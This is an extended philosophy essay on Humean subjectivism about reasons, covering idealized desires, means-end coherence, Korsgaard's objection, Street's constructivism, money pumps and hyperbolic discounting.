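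David Lewis proposed a third justification, which appeals to how people already think. Someone who is unsure whether a thing would be good for them tries to imagine it more fully, then trusts the resulting desire more. Enoch replies that people ordinarily think values are independent of us. They imagine things more fully because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that this helps them find out what is valuable, so the practice does not support the theory that informed desires *make* things valuable.

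The one justification Enoch does not rule out is revisionary. A subjectivist can admit that ordinary thought about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible, including the habit of trusting informed desires. Sobel points out that Lewis, Railton, Williams and others offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so Enoch's conclusion is a problem for fewer philosophers than it first seems. But taking the revisionary approach weakens Williams's argument about the petrol case. He relied on how odd it sounds to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and a philosopher who proposes to revise ordinary thought about reasons cannot rely so heavily on how it sounds.

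### Sobel's ice cream test

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the best justification. Suppose you want to find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. You might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. You can do all this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer, or even knowing which one she is eating.

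These precautions do reveal a fact, but it is what eating each flavour is like for her. Sobel says the same about informed desires. Information gives people an accurate picture of an option, including what it would be like to live with it, and their desires then settle its value. A desire formed without such a picture is, "in a sense", for the option as the person falsely imagines it. He accepts that it is still true that the person wants the option, but he claims that the desire does not respond to what the option is really like, which is what people often mean when they say they did not *really* want something.

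A committee's vote offers a parallel. Suppose a club's policy is whatever its committee votes for, and no policy is correct before the vote. If somebody hands out the wrong document and the members approve it thinking it is another, there is a good case for voting again because they didn't know what they were voting on. That case holds even if no policy is the right one. The watch is different because it has no beliefs about the time that could be true or false.

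### Does this need a standard beyond the person's desires?

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel, Enoch starts again from the fact that philosophers who reduce normative truths to people's responses rarely count all of those responses. He maintains that they still owe a justification for privileging some over others.

The ice cream test does not fully explain why a false belief should count against a want. Before the test began, the woman presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so the test only tells her which flavour will serve that end. Sobel credits this objection to an anonymous referee. The test leaves open whether information has any authority over what she wants for its own sake.

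Another question is why accuracy should determine which desires count. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, considers a rule that counts only the desires a person has on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat. Such a rule would not presuppose that some things are worthier of desire than others, but it would be arbitrary. He prefers accuracy because he thinks it reveals what people really care about, though he admits that some people will not agree that this is true of them. The accuracy rule therefore does not get its authority from those people's desires. Williams tried to avoid this problem by saying every rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed, so that the correction comes from within S, the deliberator's own set of motivations. But some people would rather not know certain things, and it is unclear why a false belief should matter less in their case.

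So Sobel does rely on a standard that a person's desires do not supply. This seems less damaging than Enoch suggests, because any subjectivist needs some rule about which desires count, and "count them all" is also a rule. A rule would be fatal to subjectivism if it depended on some objects being more worth wanting than others, but Sobel's does not, since a fully informed person could want almost anything, including things most people find repugnant.

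Sobel's reply also suits some kinds of desire better than others. Jian distinguishes liking a thing, which is being disposed to enjoy it, from being motivated to bring something about. False beliefs easily lead people to want what they will not like. But Jian describes a pregnant woman who is committed to becoming a full-time mother. She may be wrong about what that life is like and may not enjoy it, but she does not care whether she will, so it is hard to claim that she does not really want it.

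The Europeans who searched South America for the golden kingdom of El Dorado had a different problem, which was that it did not exist. They may have known exactly what finding it would be like, and they would have enjoyed finding it. Jian concludes that the fault in many misinformed desires is that nobody can fulfil them. He argues that desires of this sort aim at changing the world, so one that cannot do so is defective by its own standard. He accepts that this commits Humeans to a rational principle about the content of desires, namely that people should not want what is not even minimally feasible. Most Humeans have thought they could do without such a principle.

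### Correcting a belief and replacing a desire

Dale Dorsey complains that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. Hubin distinguishes two of these roles in *Desires, Whims and Values*. Some theorists use idealization only to filter out any desire that would not survive full information. More often, theorists also use it to give people reasons based on desires they do not have but would acquire with full information.

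Hubin objects to both. He imagines a woman who loves the taste of tripe. If she were vividly aware that it is the lining of an animal's stomach, squeamishness would end her desire and she would never want to eat it again. She has no principled objection to eating it, and may even know already where it comes from. Hubin thinks she has a reason to eat tripe and, as things are, no reason not to. On his view, the filter wrongly removes a desire she has, and the generating process supplies an aversion she lacks. James Griffin makes a similar point about acquired tastes, which Heathwood (2014) recounts in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Griffin might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now, with his palate untrained, would not benefit him.

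Hubin's alternative is to take people's desires as they are, without correcting them. He counts only final desires, which he calls basic, and says that people have most reason to do whatever would in fact best satisfy those desires. His example is Gil, who wants the attention of a woman who likes muscular men, and so wants to buy a body-building course he has seen in a comic book. Because the course does not work, Gil has no reason to buy it, and we can say so without asking what he would want if he were better informed.

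The petrol case works in the same way if the man's final desire is for gin. A friend who tells him what is in the bottle corrects a belief and leaves that desire unchanged. The friend would be replacing the desire if they appealed instead to, for example, one that the man would have if he knew more about what gin does to the liver. Enoch's watch raises a difficulty for anyone who replaces desires, because they need to explain what makes the new desire better than the old one. The friend does not face this difficulty, because they accept the man's desire for gin and only point out that this is not gin.

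Counting only final desires also handles the El Dorado case without Jian's principle about feasibility. If the explorers wanted to find the golden kingdom for its own sake, no voyage would have satisfied that desire, so it gave them no reason to set sail. A Humean does not have to call the desire irrational.

Enoch anticipated this answer. In a footnote that Sobel quotes, he asks why only final desires should count, and says that this restriction needs a justification just as idealizing does. There is a fairly good justification. Heathwood describes a woman who wants it to snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. She has to cancel the trip, and it snows. The snow does her no good, and she would presumably agree. Since she cared only about the skiing, ignoring her desire for snow leaves out nothing that mattered to her. The restriction is less convincing in Heathwood's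 example of a father who hopes to see top marks on his son's report card. The father may want them only for what they will lead to, yet it seems good for him to get what he hoped for.

Some ill-informed desires are final. Heathwood imagines that he is longing for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, and it is exactly the pie that he thinks it is. But he also wants other things, which the allergic reaction would prevent. In Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, satisfying a final desire is worth as much as the desire is strong, and frustrating it is equally bad. Suppose that the desire for pie has a strength of 8, and that his desires to feel well tonight and go for a hike tomorrow have a combined strength of 30. Then

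eating the pie: 8 − 30 = −22  
leaving the pie: −8 + 30 = +22.

He is better off not eating the pie, although eating it would be good in itself. His desire for pie still counts in full, and his ignorance matters only because it keeps him from seeing how eating the pie would affect his other desires.

### The high-school sweetheart

Sobel gives a harder case. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She does not know that they are incompatible, or that the marriage would be unsatisfying and would not last.

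If she ultimately wants a happy marriage, she is in the same position as Gil. Marrying this man is a poor means to that end, so she has made a means-end error. She may also have described her desire too loosely. Hubin discusses W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic charm to wish his dead son alive again. What comes to the door appears to be the son's mangled body, reanimated. Hubin says that the father got what he wished for but not what he wanted. In the same way, the woman may say that she wants to marry her sweetheart when she really wants the two of them to be happy together. Marrying him won't give her that, and we can recognize this without correcting her desire.

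This is a reasonable account of many such cases, but a Humean cannot assume that it fits them all. If every disappointment proved that the person had wanted something else, nobody could have wanted the wrong thing for its own sake, and the theory would be true by stipulation. Sobel explains that Hubin avoids this by treating disappointment as a sign that the final desire was missing all along, not as what makes it missing. The sign can mislead, because information can also destroy a final desire, as it does with the tripe. So even if the woman would stop wanting to marry him on learning the truth, this does not show that she wanted him only as a means.

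Suppose she wants to be married to this man for its own sake, but wouldn't if she knew what he was like to live with. Marrying him would give her exactly what she wants. Heathwood can say that the marriage would be bad for her overall if it frustrated enough of her other desires. He also requires that she still have the desire when she gets what she wanted, so if she stops wanting the marriage soon after the wedding, it stops benefiting her then. But she has to decide before the wedding, while she still wants it. If all final desires count, and no others do, she has some reason to marry him, even if her other desires far outweigh it. Jian's principle does not remove this reason, because marrying him is feasible.

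Williams and Sobel can say that she has no such reason, because her desire depends on a false picture of him. They only have to discount a desire she already has, not supply a new one. But discounting the desire goes further than correcting her belief, and for that step a Humean needs Sobel's argument about wanting a thing as it is.

The disagreement makes little difference if a friend can tell her the truth. It matters more if she will not listen and the friend considers hiding the man's letters. If all final desires count, the friend would be thwarting a desire that gives her some reason to marry him, even if doing so spares her something worse. On Sobel's view, the desire gives her no such reason, and the friend would need to justify only the deception.

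## Is failing to take the means to one's own ends a mistake?

Gil, who wants the useless body-building course, and Hume's man, who fetches the short ladder, both have false beliefs about means, and Hume recognised no other mistake about means. But people also fail to pursue their ends when they know exactly what they must do. In an example of John Broome's, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in a burning hotel knows that the open window is the only way out, and that he will escape only if he forms the intention to go through it. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill and sings happily until the fire kills him.

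No new information could have saved this man. If he made a mistake, it was not one of the two kinds Hume recognized, and a Humean subjectivist who calls it a mistake has to explain what was wrong.

People can also choose means that work but cost too much. Suppose someone takes a job in Alaska for the money and flies there, although the ticket costs more than he will earn and a merchant ship would have taken him for nothing. If he thought the ticket was cheap, he had a false belief. If he knew the price, he defeated his purpose in taking the job, and no false belief explains why.

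### Means-end incoherence

The man on the windowsill is means-end incoherent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this state, a person is in it when, at one and the same time, she

- intends an end E,
- believes that she will achieve E only if she intends M, and
- does not intend M.

This definition covers fewer cases than one might expect. A man who intends to go to Alaska and believes that a flight would get him there is not incoherent if he does not intend to fly, because he may intend to sail. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since she can expect the tooth to come out whether or not she intends the pain, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. A new student who intends to earn a doctorate knows she will eventually have to intend to hand in the final paperwork, but she can trust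 herself to form that intention when the time comes. Joseph Raz concludes that people may very rarely have the opportunity to be incoherent in this way.

The definition also applies only to ends that people intend, not to everything they want. Someone can want an expensive car, refuse to take the sort of job that would pay for one, and go on wanting it without being incoherent. So although Humeans tie reasons to desires, leaving a desire unsatisfied is not in itself a failing of this kind, because the person must also have settled on pursuing the end.

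It doesn't matter either whether the belief about means is true. The man on the windowsill is incoherent even though he has his facts right, and he would be just as incoherent if the back staircase were clear of smoke and he didn't know it. The man who mistakes petrol for gin has a false belief, but he is coherent.

### How reasons pass from ends to means

Coherence is one matter, and what people have reason to do is another. Most philosophers accept that if someone has a reason to pursue an end, this gives her a reason to take the means, and they call this the transmission of reasons. Humeans and their opponents can agree on it, because it leaves open where the reason for the end comes from. It is harder to say exactly which means the reason passes to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several simple principles, including these two:

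According to the *necessary means* principle, if a person has reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to E, then she has some reason to do M.

According to the sufficient-means principle, if a person has reason to do E, and M is a sufficient means to E, then she has some reason to do M.

Broome gives a counterexample to the principle about sufficient means. A hungry man has reason to stop his hunger pangs. Eating a sandwich would stop them, and so would killing himself, but his hunger doesn't seem to give him any reason to kill himself. The principle about necessary means leads to a similar result. Another man might have reason to improve his college's policy, but every fellow has to approve the change and one old don never will. If killing the don is the only way to get the policy through, the principle implies that the man has some reason to kill him.

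Some philosophers, including Raz and Mark Schroeder, reply that there is such a reason in these cases, and that saying so sounds absurd only because nobody would bother to mention a reason so heavily outweighed. This reply is harder to accept for a means that adds nothing. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would cancel the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The doctor ought not to give the second drug, however weak the reasons against giving it. That suggests she has no reason to give it, since even a very weak reason would outweigh the reasons against if they were weak enough.

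On stronger versions of these principles, the reason for the means is as strong as the reason for the end. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's case of Professor Procrastinate is a problem for the strong version about necessary means. A journal has asked Procrastinate to review a book, and he ought to write the review. He cannot write it without accepting the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write it. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that if she accepts, she very probably will write the review.

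Some invented numbers show the difference. By the measure of each professor's desires, let a finished review be worth 10, accepting without writing −5, because the journal loses months, and declining 0. If Procrastinate has a 10 per cent chance of writing and Dispatch a 90 per cent chance, the expected values of accepting are

Procrastinate: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5  
Dispatch: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = +8.5.

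So Dispatch should accept, and it seems Procrastinate should not, even though neither can write the review without accepting. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do.

Applying the principles repeatedly causes other problems, as two examples by Ryan Millsap show. In the first, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette, so he has reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf is sufficient for baking a loaf, so he has a reason to do that too, even though it would use up the flour for the cake. In the second, a woman has reason to post a letter. To post it, she must do at least one of two things: post the letter or set fire to the library. Setting fire to the library is sufficient for doing at least one of them. If we accept both principles, she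 therefore has a reason to set fire to the library and, by the same argument, to do anything else.

A Humean can avoid these results by asking, as the desire-based theories do, what would best satisfy a person's strongest desires taken as a whole, rather than passing reasons along a chain. Baking the giant loaf fails this test because it leaves Kenny without a cake, and killing the don fails it for anyone who cares more about not being a murderer than about college policy. The traveller who knowingly pays too much for his flight also does what he has less reason to do, if he cares more about the money than about flying. Here the desire-based theorist goes beyond Hume, who says it is not contrary to reason to prefer "even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

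### Did Hume think reason requires anything of action?

Philosophers often use "Humean" for the thesis that the only kind of practical rationality is instrumental rationality, the taking of suitable means to one's ends. Hume himself may not have held this thesis. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, calls his own view "neo-Humean" because, as people commonly use the word, "Hume seems not to be a Humean".

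Hume held that intentions and actions can be neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have concluded from this that he was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, who thought that no action could be contrary to reason, even one that defeats the agent's own purposes. On this reading, Hume would have to say that Broome's man either could not exist or is not irrational.

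Others, including Kieran Setiya, reject the sceptical reading. Elizabeth Radcliffe argues that Hume does have an instrumentalist theory of practical reasoning, on which reason's only practical function is to identify the means to people's ends, while something other than reason fixes the ends. This fits the role that Hume gives reason in tracing causes and effects. But reason could identify the means without requiring anyone to take them. The man on the windowsill has already learned how to escape, so one can accept Radcliffe's account of reason and still hold that he makes neither of Hume's two errors.

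One could try to bring him under Hume's account by finding the fault in his beliefs. Some philosophers hold that to intend something involves believing that one will do it. If so, the man believes both

1. I will escape, and
2. I will escape only if I intend to go through the window.

It follows from his beliefs that he intends to go through the window, so he must believe this too or give up one of those beliefs. If he does not believe it, he has failed to draw an obvious conclusion, and if he does, he is wrong about his own intentions. Either way he fails in theoretical reason, a kind of failing Hume recognised, although not drawing a conclusion is not quite the same as having a false belief.

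Michael Bratman has a good counterexample to the idea that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. A man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride on without thinking. He can intend to stop without believing that he will. If he also failed to intend some step that he believed necessary for stopping, he would be as incoherent as the man in the hotel, but his incoherence would not depend on a belief that he will stop. This approach therefore does not cover every case, and a Humean who wants to criticise people for not taking the means will probably have to go further than Hume did.

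### Korsgaard's objection

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that Humeans are not entitled to criticise people for failing to take the means to their own ends. She begins from the idea that a norm must be something a person can break. Hubin illustrates this idea with a king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* who boasts that even the sun obeys him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys the king, because he commands only what would happen anyway, and for the same reason he has no authority over anyone.

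On Korsgaard's reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what she wants most, and infers what she wants most from what she does. Suppose a student says her end is to finish her thesis, but she spends the evening watching television. On this reading, watching television must be what she wanted most, so it was her end, and she took effective means to it. We could say the same whatever she did, so she could never fail to pursue her ends, and telling her to pursue them would be empty.

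To avoid this, a Humean has to distinguish the student's ends from what she does. In a passage that Hubin quotes, Korsgaard considers two ways of doing so. A Humean might say that the student's ends are what she has *reason* to want, but this gives reason a role in determining ends, which Humeans deny. Or a Humean might say that her end is what she "really wants", which is to finish the thesis. Korsgaard argues that reason must then require people to do what they really want even when they are tempted not to. This requirement is not a means to anything the student wants. Korsgaard concludes that a Humean who accepts it has gone beyond instrumental rationality.

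Giving the student another desire, such as a desire to take the means to her ends, would not help. If she does not take the means to the ends she already has, she might not take the means to this one either. In a similar story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles keeps adding premises that say the conclusion follows, and the tortoise accepts each one but still refuses to draw the conclusion.

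*Against all reason?* (Finlay 2009) reports related arguments by the rationalists Hampton and Thomas Nagel. They point out that whatever people desire, they ought to take the means to their ends, so this "ought" cannot depend on any particular desire. Hampton also doubts that this "ought" is less mysterious than a moral one. Many Humeans cannot see how anything in the world that science describes could require a person to keep a promise she does not care about keeping. But it is just as hard to see what in that world requires her to take the means to what she does care about. If Humeans accept the second requirement, they need a better reason for rejecting the first.

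Korsgaard's solution is that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". Someone who wills an end and neglects the means therefore fails to live up to her own commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Korsgaard takes this commitment to involve seeing the end as good in some way, but people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and they can be incoherent about those too. Korsgaard also argues that someone who was *always* diverted from her ends by timidity, idleness or depression would have no will of her own, but this does not apply to a student who wastes one evening. Her explanation therefore has trouble with some of the same cases as Hume's, though her objection can succeed even if her solution fails.

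### What Humeans can reply

Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that a norm nobody could break would be worthless, but he does not think Humeans have to identify people's ends with what they do. Conduct is evidence of what people want, often the best evidence, but it does not constitute what they want. He doubts that Hume thought otherwise, since Hume wrote of people who choose means "insufficient for the design'd end", which would be impossible if their end were always whatever they did.

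Hubin gives the example of Amelia, who keeps saying things that start quarrels with her overbearing mother. She says them voluntarily but does not want the quarrels, so a Humean can tell her that she has a reason to stop. Now suppose that Amelia tries to keep the peace because she believes harmony will in time lead to a healthier relationship, which is what she wants most. If only standing up to her mother would in fact bring that about, then even what she deliberately pursues does not serve her end. The student's case is easier still for Hubin. If she values finishing the thesis more than watching television, watching television does not change that.

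That leaves Korsgaard's question of why people ought to pursue what they really want. Hubin grants that the answer is not an instrumental principle. Humeans hold both that reasons pass from ends to means and that reasons ultimately depend on what a person desires or values. But Hubin denies that there must already be a reason for an end before it can give someone a reason.

Hubin compares his view to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's theory of law, in which a statute is legally valid if it meets the tests laid down in a society's most basic legal rule. That rule is neither valid nor invalid, and people simply accept it. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which people used to check other measurements but which could not itself be the wrong length. Similarly, Hubin treats a person's ultimate ends as facts about her psychology that are neither advisable nor inadvisable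 in themselves. For an action to be rationally advisable is just for it to stand in the right relation to those ends.

This answers Korsgaard, but Hubin accepts that saying someone has a reason, in his sense, does not amount to recommending the action outright. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons that those values give them. A rationalist may object that he has changed the subject, because she wanted to know what people ought to do and he has told her only what would serve their ends. But a Humean needs no more than this to call Broome's man mistaken, since staying on the windowsill is a failure by the standard of the man's own wish to live.

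James Dreier tries to use Carroll's story to support the Humean. No argument could give the tortoise a reason to believe anything, because he will not draw conclusions. Likewise, Dreier says, nobody could give a reason for action to someone who refused to reason from ends to means. He infers that accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of having reasons at all, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the second claim does not follow from the first. Even if people must be able to reason from ends to means in order to have reasons, that does not settle what their reasons are.

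Finlay gives up the general norm that Korsgaard and Hampton want Humeans to explain. In *Against All Reason?* he says that such a norm would have to meet two conditions. Roughly, it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it (reasonable expectation), and they must be able to violate it (possible violation). He examines versions by Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard and concludes that some meet one condition and some the other, but none meets both.

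People can break the rule "Take the means to everything you desire", but nobody could reasonably expect them to keep it, since they desire far more than they can pursue. "Take the means to whatever you wholeheartedly will" is more reasonable. But if the man on the windowsill makes no move towards the window, we may begin to doubt that he wholeheartedly wills to live, and if he does not, he has not broken the rule.

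Finlay proposes that, instead of a general norm, each desire for an end supplies its own requirement to pursue the means. The man's desire to live requires him to go through the window, and his desire to sing, if he has one, requires something else. A rationalist will point out that we can still make the general claim that people ought to take the means to their ends. Finlay could accept this as a summary of many separate requirements but deny that it is their source. Hampton would then have no single requirement, independent of all desires, to compare with the requirements of morality. But Finlay loses a simple account of what is wrong with the man's state of mind as a whole, because on this proposal the man fails to do what one of his desires requires, and everybody does that all the time.

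### Street's flight to Rome

Sharon Street, a philosopher who calls her view Humean constructivism, tries to derive the requirement from what it is to value something. For Street, people value an end when they judge that they have reason to pursue it, and what they really have reason to do depends on judgments of this kind. In *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Selim Berker sets out her argument in four steps. In terms of her own example, they are:

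1. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that taking a plane is the only way to do so. If she considers the matter with full awareness, she judges that she has a reason to take a plane.
2. Now suppose that a plane is the only way but she does not know it. By her own lights, she still has a reason to take one.
3. The judgment that she has a reason to take a plane therefore "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons.
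4. A judgment about a person's reasons is true if it withstands scrutiny in this way. So she has a reason to take a plane.

Street thinks the first step is true by definition. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, quotes her comparison with a "parent" who has no children and so is not a parent. Likewise, if someone says she must get to Rome and sees that she has to fly, but "judges" that she has no reason whatever to fly, she is not really judging that she must get to Rome. Street claims to reach the conclusion without assuming that anything in particular is worth doing.

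Berker accepts for the sake of argument that the first three steps are conceptual truths, but he denies that the fourth is. He imagines that the woman judges that *somebody else* has conclusive reason to get to Rome. If she is fully aware that he can get there only by plane, she will judge that he has a reason to take one, and that judgment withstands scrutiny from her standpoint. But it does not follow that he has such a reason, because her judgments do not settle what his reasons are. To reach Street's conclusion, we have to assume that a person's judgments settle that person's *own* reasons. Berker says that this is a substantive assumption about reasons and does not follow from what judging is, though he does not say that it is false.

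The objection seems right, but it is less of a problem for other Humeans than for Street. Hubin openly assumes that a person's own values determine what is rationally advisable for that person, whereas Street wanted to derive this from the concept of valuing alone.

Street's rule about means also covers only necessary means. According to *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, it therefore gives no reason to choose any particular means when there is more than one way of reaching an end. If a woman judges that she ought to have lunch and could have soup or salad, the rule gives her no reason to have the soup in particular. If Street extended the rule to sufficient means, she would face Broome's problem about hunger and suicide. Someone who judges that she ought to stop being hungry would have a reason to kill herself, because that would end her hunger, even if she firmly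 judges that she has no reason at all to do so.

The Rome argument explains mistakes about means better than it explains incoherence. If the woman does not know that she has to fly, she is missing a reason that she has on her own terms, which Greif calls an "instrumental mistake". But if she knows it and insists that she has no reason to fly, Street says that she does not really value getting to Rome, in which case she is not failing to pursue any end of hers. The man in the hotel, by contrast, may judge that he has every reason to go through the window and still not intend to. Street can say that he has a reason and fails to act on it, but her account of *judging* does not explain what is wrong with not *intending*.

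### Drop the end, take the means or revise the belief

So far it may seem that an incoherent person ought to take the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why that cannot be right in general. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, but he does not intend to kill him. The rule that produces the difficulty has a narrow scope, because the requirement applies only to the last part of the sentence:

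*Narrow scope:* if a person intends E and believes that intending M is necessary for it, she is required to intend M.

If whatever rationality requires is something people ought to do, then the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival. Broome and others therefore give the requirement a wide scope, so that it applies to the whole combination:

On the wide-scope reading, a person is required either to intend M, not to intend E, or not to believe that intending M is necessary for E.

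The ruler can now meet the requirement by giving up power or by revising his belief, for example if he learns that the rival is about to go into exile. So an adviser who knew only that he was incoherent could tell him that something had to change, but not which of his attitudes was at fault. To say more, a Humean adviser would have to know whether the belief is true and how the ruler's wish for power compares with his other desires. If he cares more about not being a murderer than about staying in power, he should give up the end of staying in power.

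According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, critics object that the wide-scope rule treats the three ways out as equally good. The man in the hotel could become coherent by persuading himself that he will survive without going through the window, but that seems much less rational than jumping. A Humean can explain part of the difference, because the new belief would be false and would defeat his wish to live. But then this way out is bad because of the false belief and its effects, not because it violates the requirement of coherence.

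Another objection is that sometimes a person can become coherent in only one way. If the ruler cannot give up his ambition or his belief, he can become coherent only by intending to kill his rival. Given the principle that people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, he ought to intend the killing. One reply is to reject that principle, which the case of Professor Procrastinate already gave us reason to doubt. Bratman instead suggests that we have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing ourselves, and that this reason no longer applies when someone cannot revise his ends. But a man who does not know that his ambition is fixed might reflect carefully and decide to kill. He seems to be governing himself, so the reason would still apply.

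The remaining question is why anyone should be coherent at all. Jonathan Way points out that people who intend an end without intending the means waste effort planning for the end and checking their progress towards it. A Humean can accept this as a reason for anyone who would rather spend the effort on something else. John Brunero offers an explanation that applies more widely. If an incoherent person's belief about the means is true, she will not achieve her end without intending the means. So unless something changes, either her belief is false or her intention will fail. The man on the windowsill has a true belief, so his intention to live fails. For a Humean, whether he should have climbed out or given up that intention depends on how much he wanted to live.

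## Is inconsistency among a person's desires a mistake?

Unlike means-end incoherence, conflicting desires need not involve a false belief or an intention that will fail. A man on a diet may want to eat an éclair and also want not to eat it. He cannot satisfy both desires, but nearly everyone has some desires that conflict, and it is not obvious that he has made a mistake.

### Two desires and two beliefs

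If the man believes both that there is an éclair left and that there is none, at least one of his beliefs is false. His two desires also conflict, but neither is false, and both are real facts about him.

In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that inconsistent desires can both be fitting because goodness differs from truth. No proposition is both true and false, but eating an éclair can be good because it is delicious and bad because it is unhealthy. They think it is fitting to want whatever is good in some respect, so it can be fitting both to want to eat the éclair and to want not to eat it. They mean this account to be neutral between theories of value, and a Humean can restate it by saying that one desire gives a person some reason to eat the éclair and the other gives some reason to abstain.

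They also defend people who leave such a conflict unresolved. Someone may want a child, to have a family and to see what the child will be like, but also want not to have one, because of the lost sleep and the fear that the child might be unhappy. After careful thought, this person still cannot judge either choice better. They need not be making either of Hume's errors, and more information may only give them more reasons on both sides.

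Some desires that seem to conflict are consistent. Frank Jackson describes wanting wine with dinner and realising that he could not then mark a set of logic exercises. His preferences form a consistent ranking, with an evening of marking first, an evening with wine second, and an evening with neither third. Feldman and Hazlett accept this account of Jackson's case but do not extend it to every case, since the person wondering about a child has no ranking yet.

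They also point out that having a child can be both good and bad, but it cannot be both best and not best. So if inconsistency is ever a mistake, we should look for it in people's rankings, where they have already weighed one desire against another.

### The money pump

The woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has gone wrong in her rankings, if she has gone wrong at all. Suppose that she has a cup of tea, and that each of these preferences is strong enough for her to pay £1 to act on it. A trader makes her three offers:

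1. She gives up the tea and £1, and gets cocoa.
2. She gives up the cocoa and £1, and gets coffee.
3. She gives up the coffee and £1, and gets tea.

Each time, she prefers what she is offered, so she accepts. She now has the tea she started with and is £3 poorer. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

A Humean can criticise this result without claiming that any drink is better than another. The woman wants to keep her money, so by her own desires, having tea and £3 less is worse than having tea. Yet the pump does not show which preference she should change, because giving up any one of the three would stop the trader. The preferences also cost her nothing if she never meets such a trader.

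She may escape even if she does meet him. Suppose she knows that all three offers are coming and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she accepts the coffee, she will then pay to swap it for tea and end up £3 poorer with the drink she started with. She would rather keep the cocoa, so she refuses the second offer. She has paid £1 for a drink she prefers to the tea, and her preferences are still circular. Philosophers have devised more persistent series of offers that catch even people who look ahead. She could protect herself by refusing every trade, but she would then miss the chance to get a drink she likes better for £1.

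Her preferences cause a difficulty even without a trader. If a waiter offers her all three drinks at once, she will prefer one of the others to whichever she takes. According to desire-based theories, people should do what would best satisfy their desires taken as a whole, but no choice would do that here. Her desires together therefore fail to settle what she has most reason to drink, which matters more to a Humean than the £3. This does not show that any of her desires is mistaken.

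Whether someone's preferences are circular depends on how we describe the options. John Broome imagines Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. He also prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that these preferences are circular. He can treat staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down mountaineering as different options, and rank the resulting four options consistently.

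But anyone accused of inconsistency could split the options in this way, and then a rule against circular preferences would forbid nothing. Broome thinks the only remedy is to say that it is irrational to care about some differences, but Humeans deny that reason determines what people should care about. A Humean might answer that what matters is whether the person actually cares about the difference. Maurice minds being a coward, whereas the woman may not care whether her cocoa was offered with tea or with coffee. This answer seems right, but it is hard to test because nobody can offer Maurice a direct choice between staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home having refused the Alps.

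### Which self is mistaken?

People's rankings can also conflict over time. Suppose that a man values a sum of money A that he will get in D days at A/(1 + D). He can have £50 on a certain day or £100 three days after it. On the day itself, he values them at

£50 now: 50/(1 + 0) = 50  
£100 in three days: 100/(1 + 3) = 25,

so he takes the £50. Ten days earlier, he would have valued them at

£50 in ten days: 50/(1 + 10) ≈ 4.5  
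£100 in thirteen days: 100/(1 + 13) ≈ 7.1,

so he would have chosen to wait for the £100. The two are equal in value to him when the £50 is two days away, and after that he prefers the £50.

Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve, and they call the switch a preference reversal. Impatience alone does not produce a reversal. If each day of delay reduced a sum's value by 20 per cent, then on the day the £50 was due, the £100 would be worth 51.2 to him and the £50 would be worth 50. On every earlier day both values would be smaller in the same proportion, so he would never switch.

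The man need not have any false beliefs. He may know both sums and both dates, and even that he will switch. His preferences on any one day are not circular either. But a trader can still exploit him. Suppose he is due to receive the £50. Ten days before, he pays £1 to exchange it for the £100, and on the day he pays another £1 to change back. He ends up with the £50 he was already due, less £2. On both days he would have preferred the £50 without the fees, so he has done badly by the standard of either day.

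It is harder to say whether his earlier or his later preference is mistaken. The earlier preference lasts longer, but having a desire for longer does not usually give a person more reason to satisfy it. The nearness of the £50 would cause a factual error if it made him believe that £100 would buy less than it will, but the formula describes how much he cares about each sum, not what he believes about it. If a person's reasons depend on their present desires, he has reason to lock the £50 away ten days ahead and reason to break the lock on the day.

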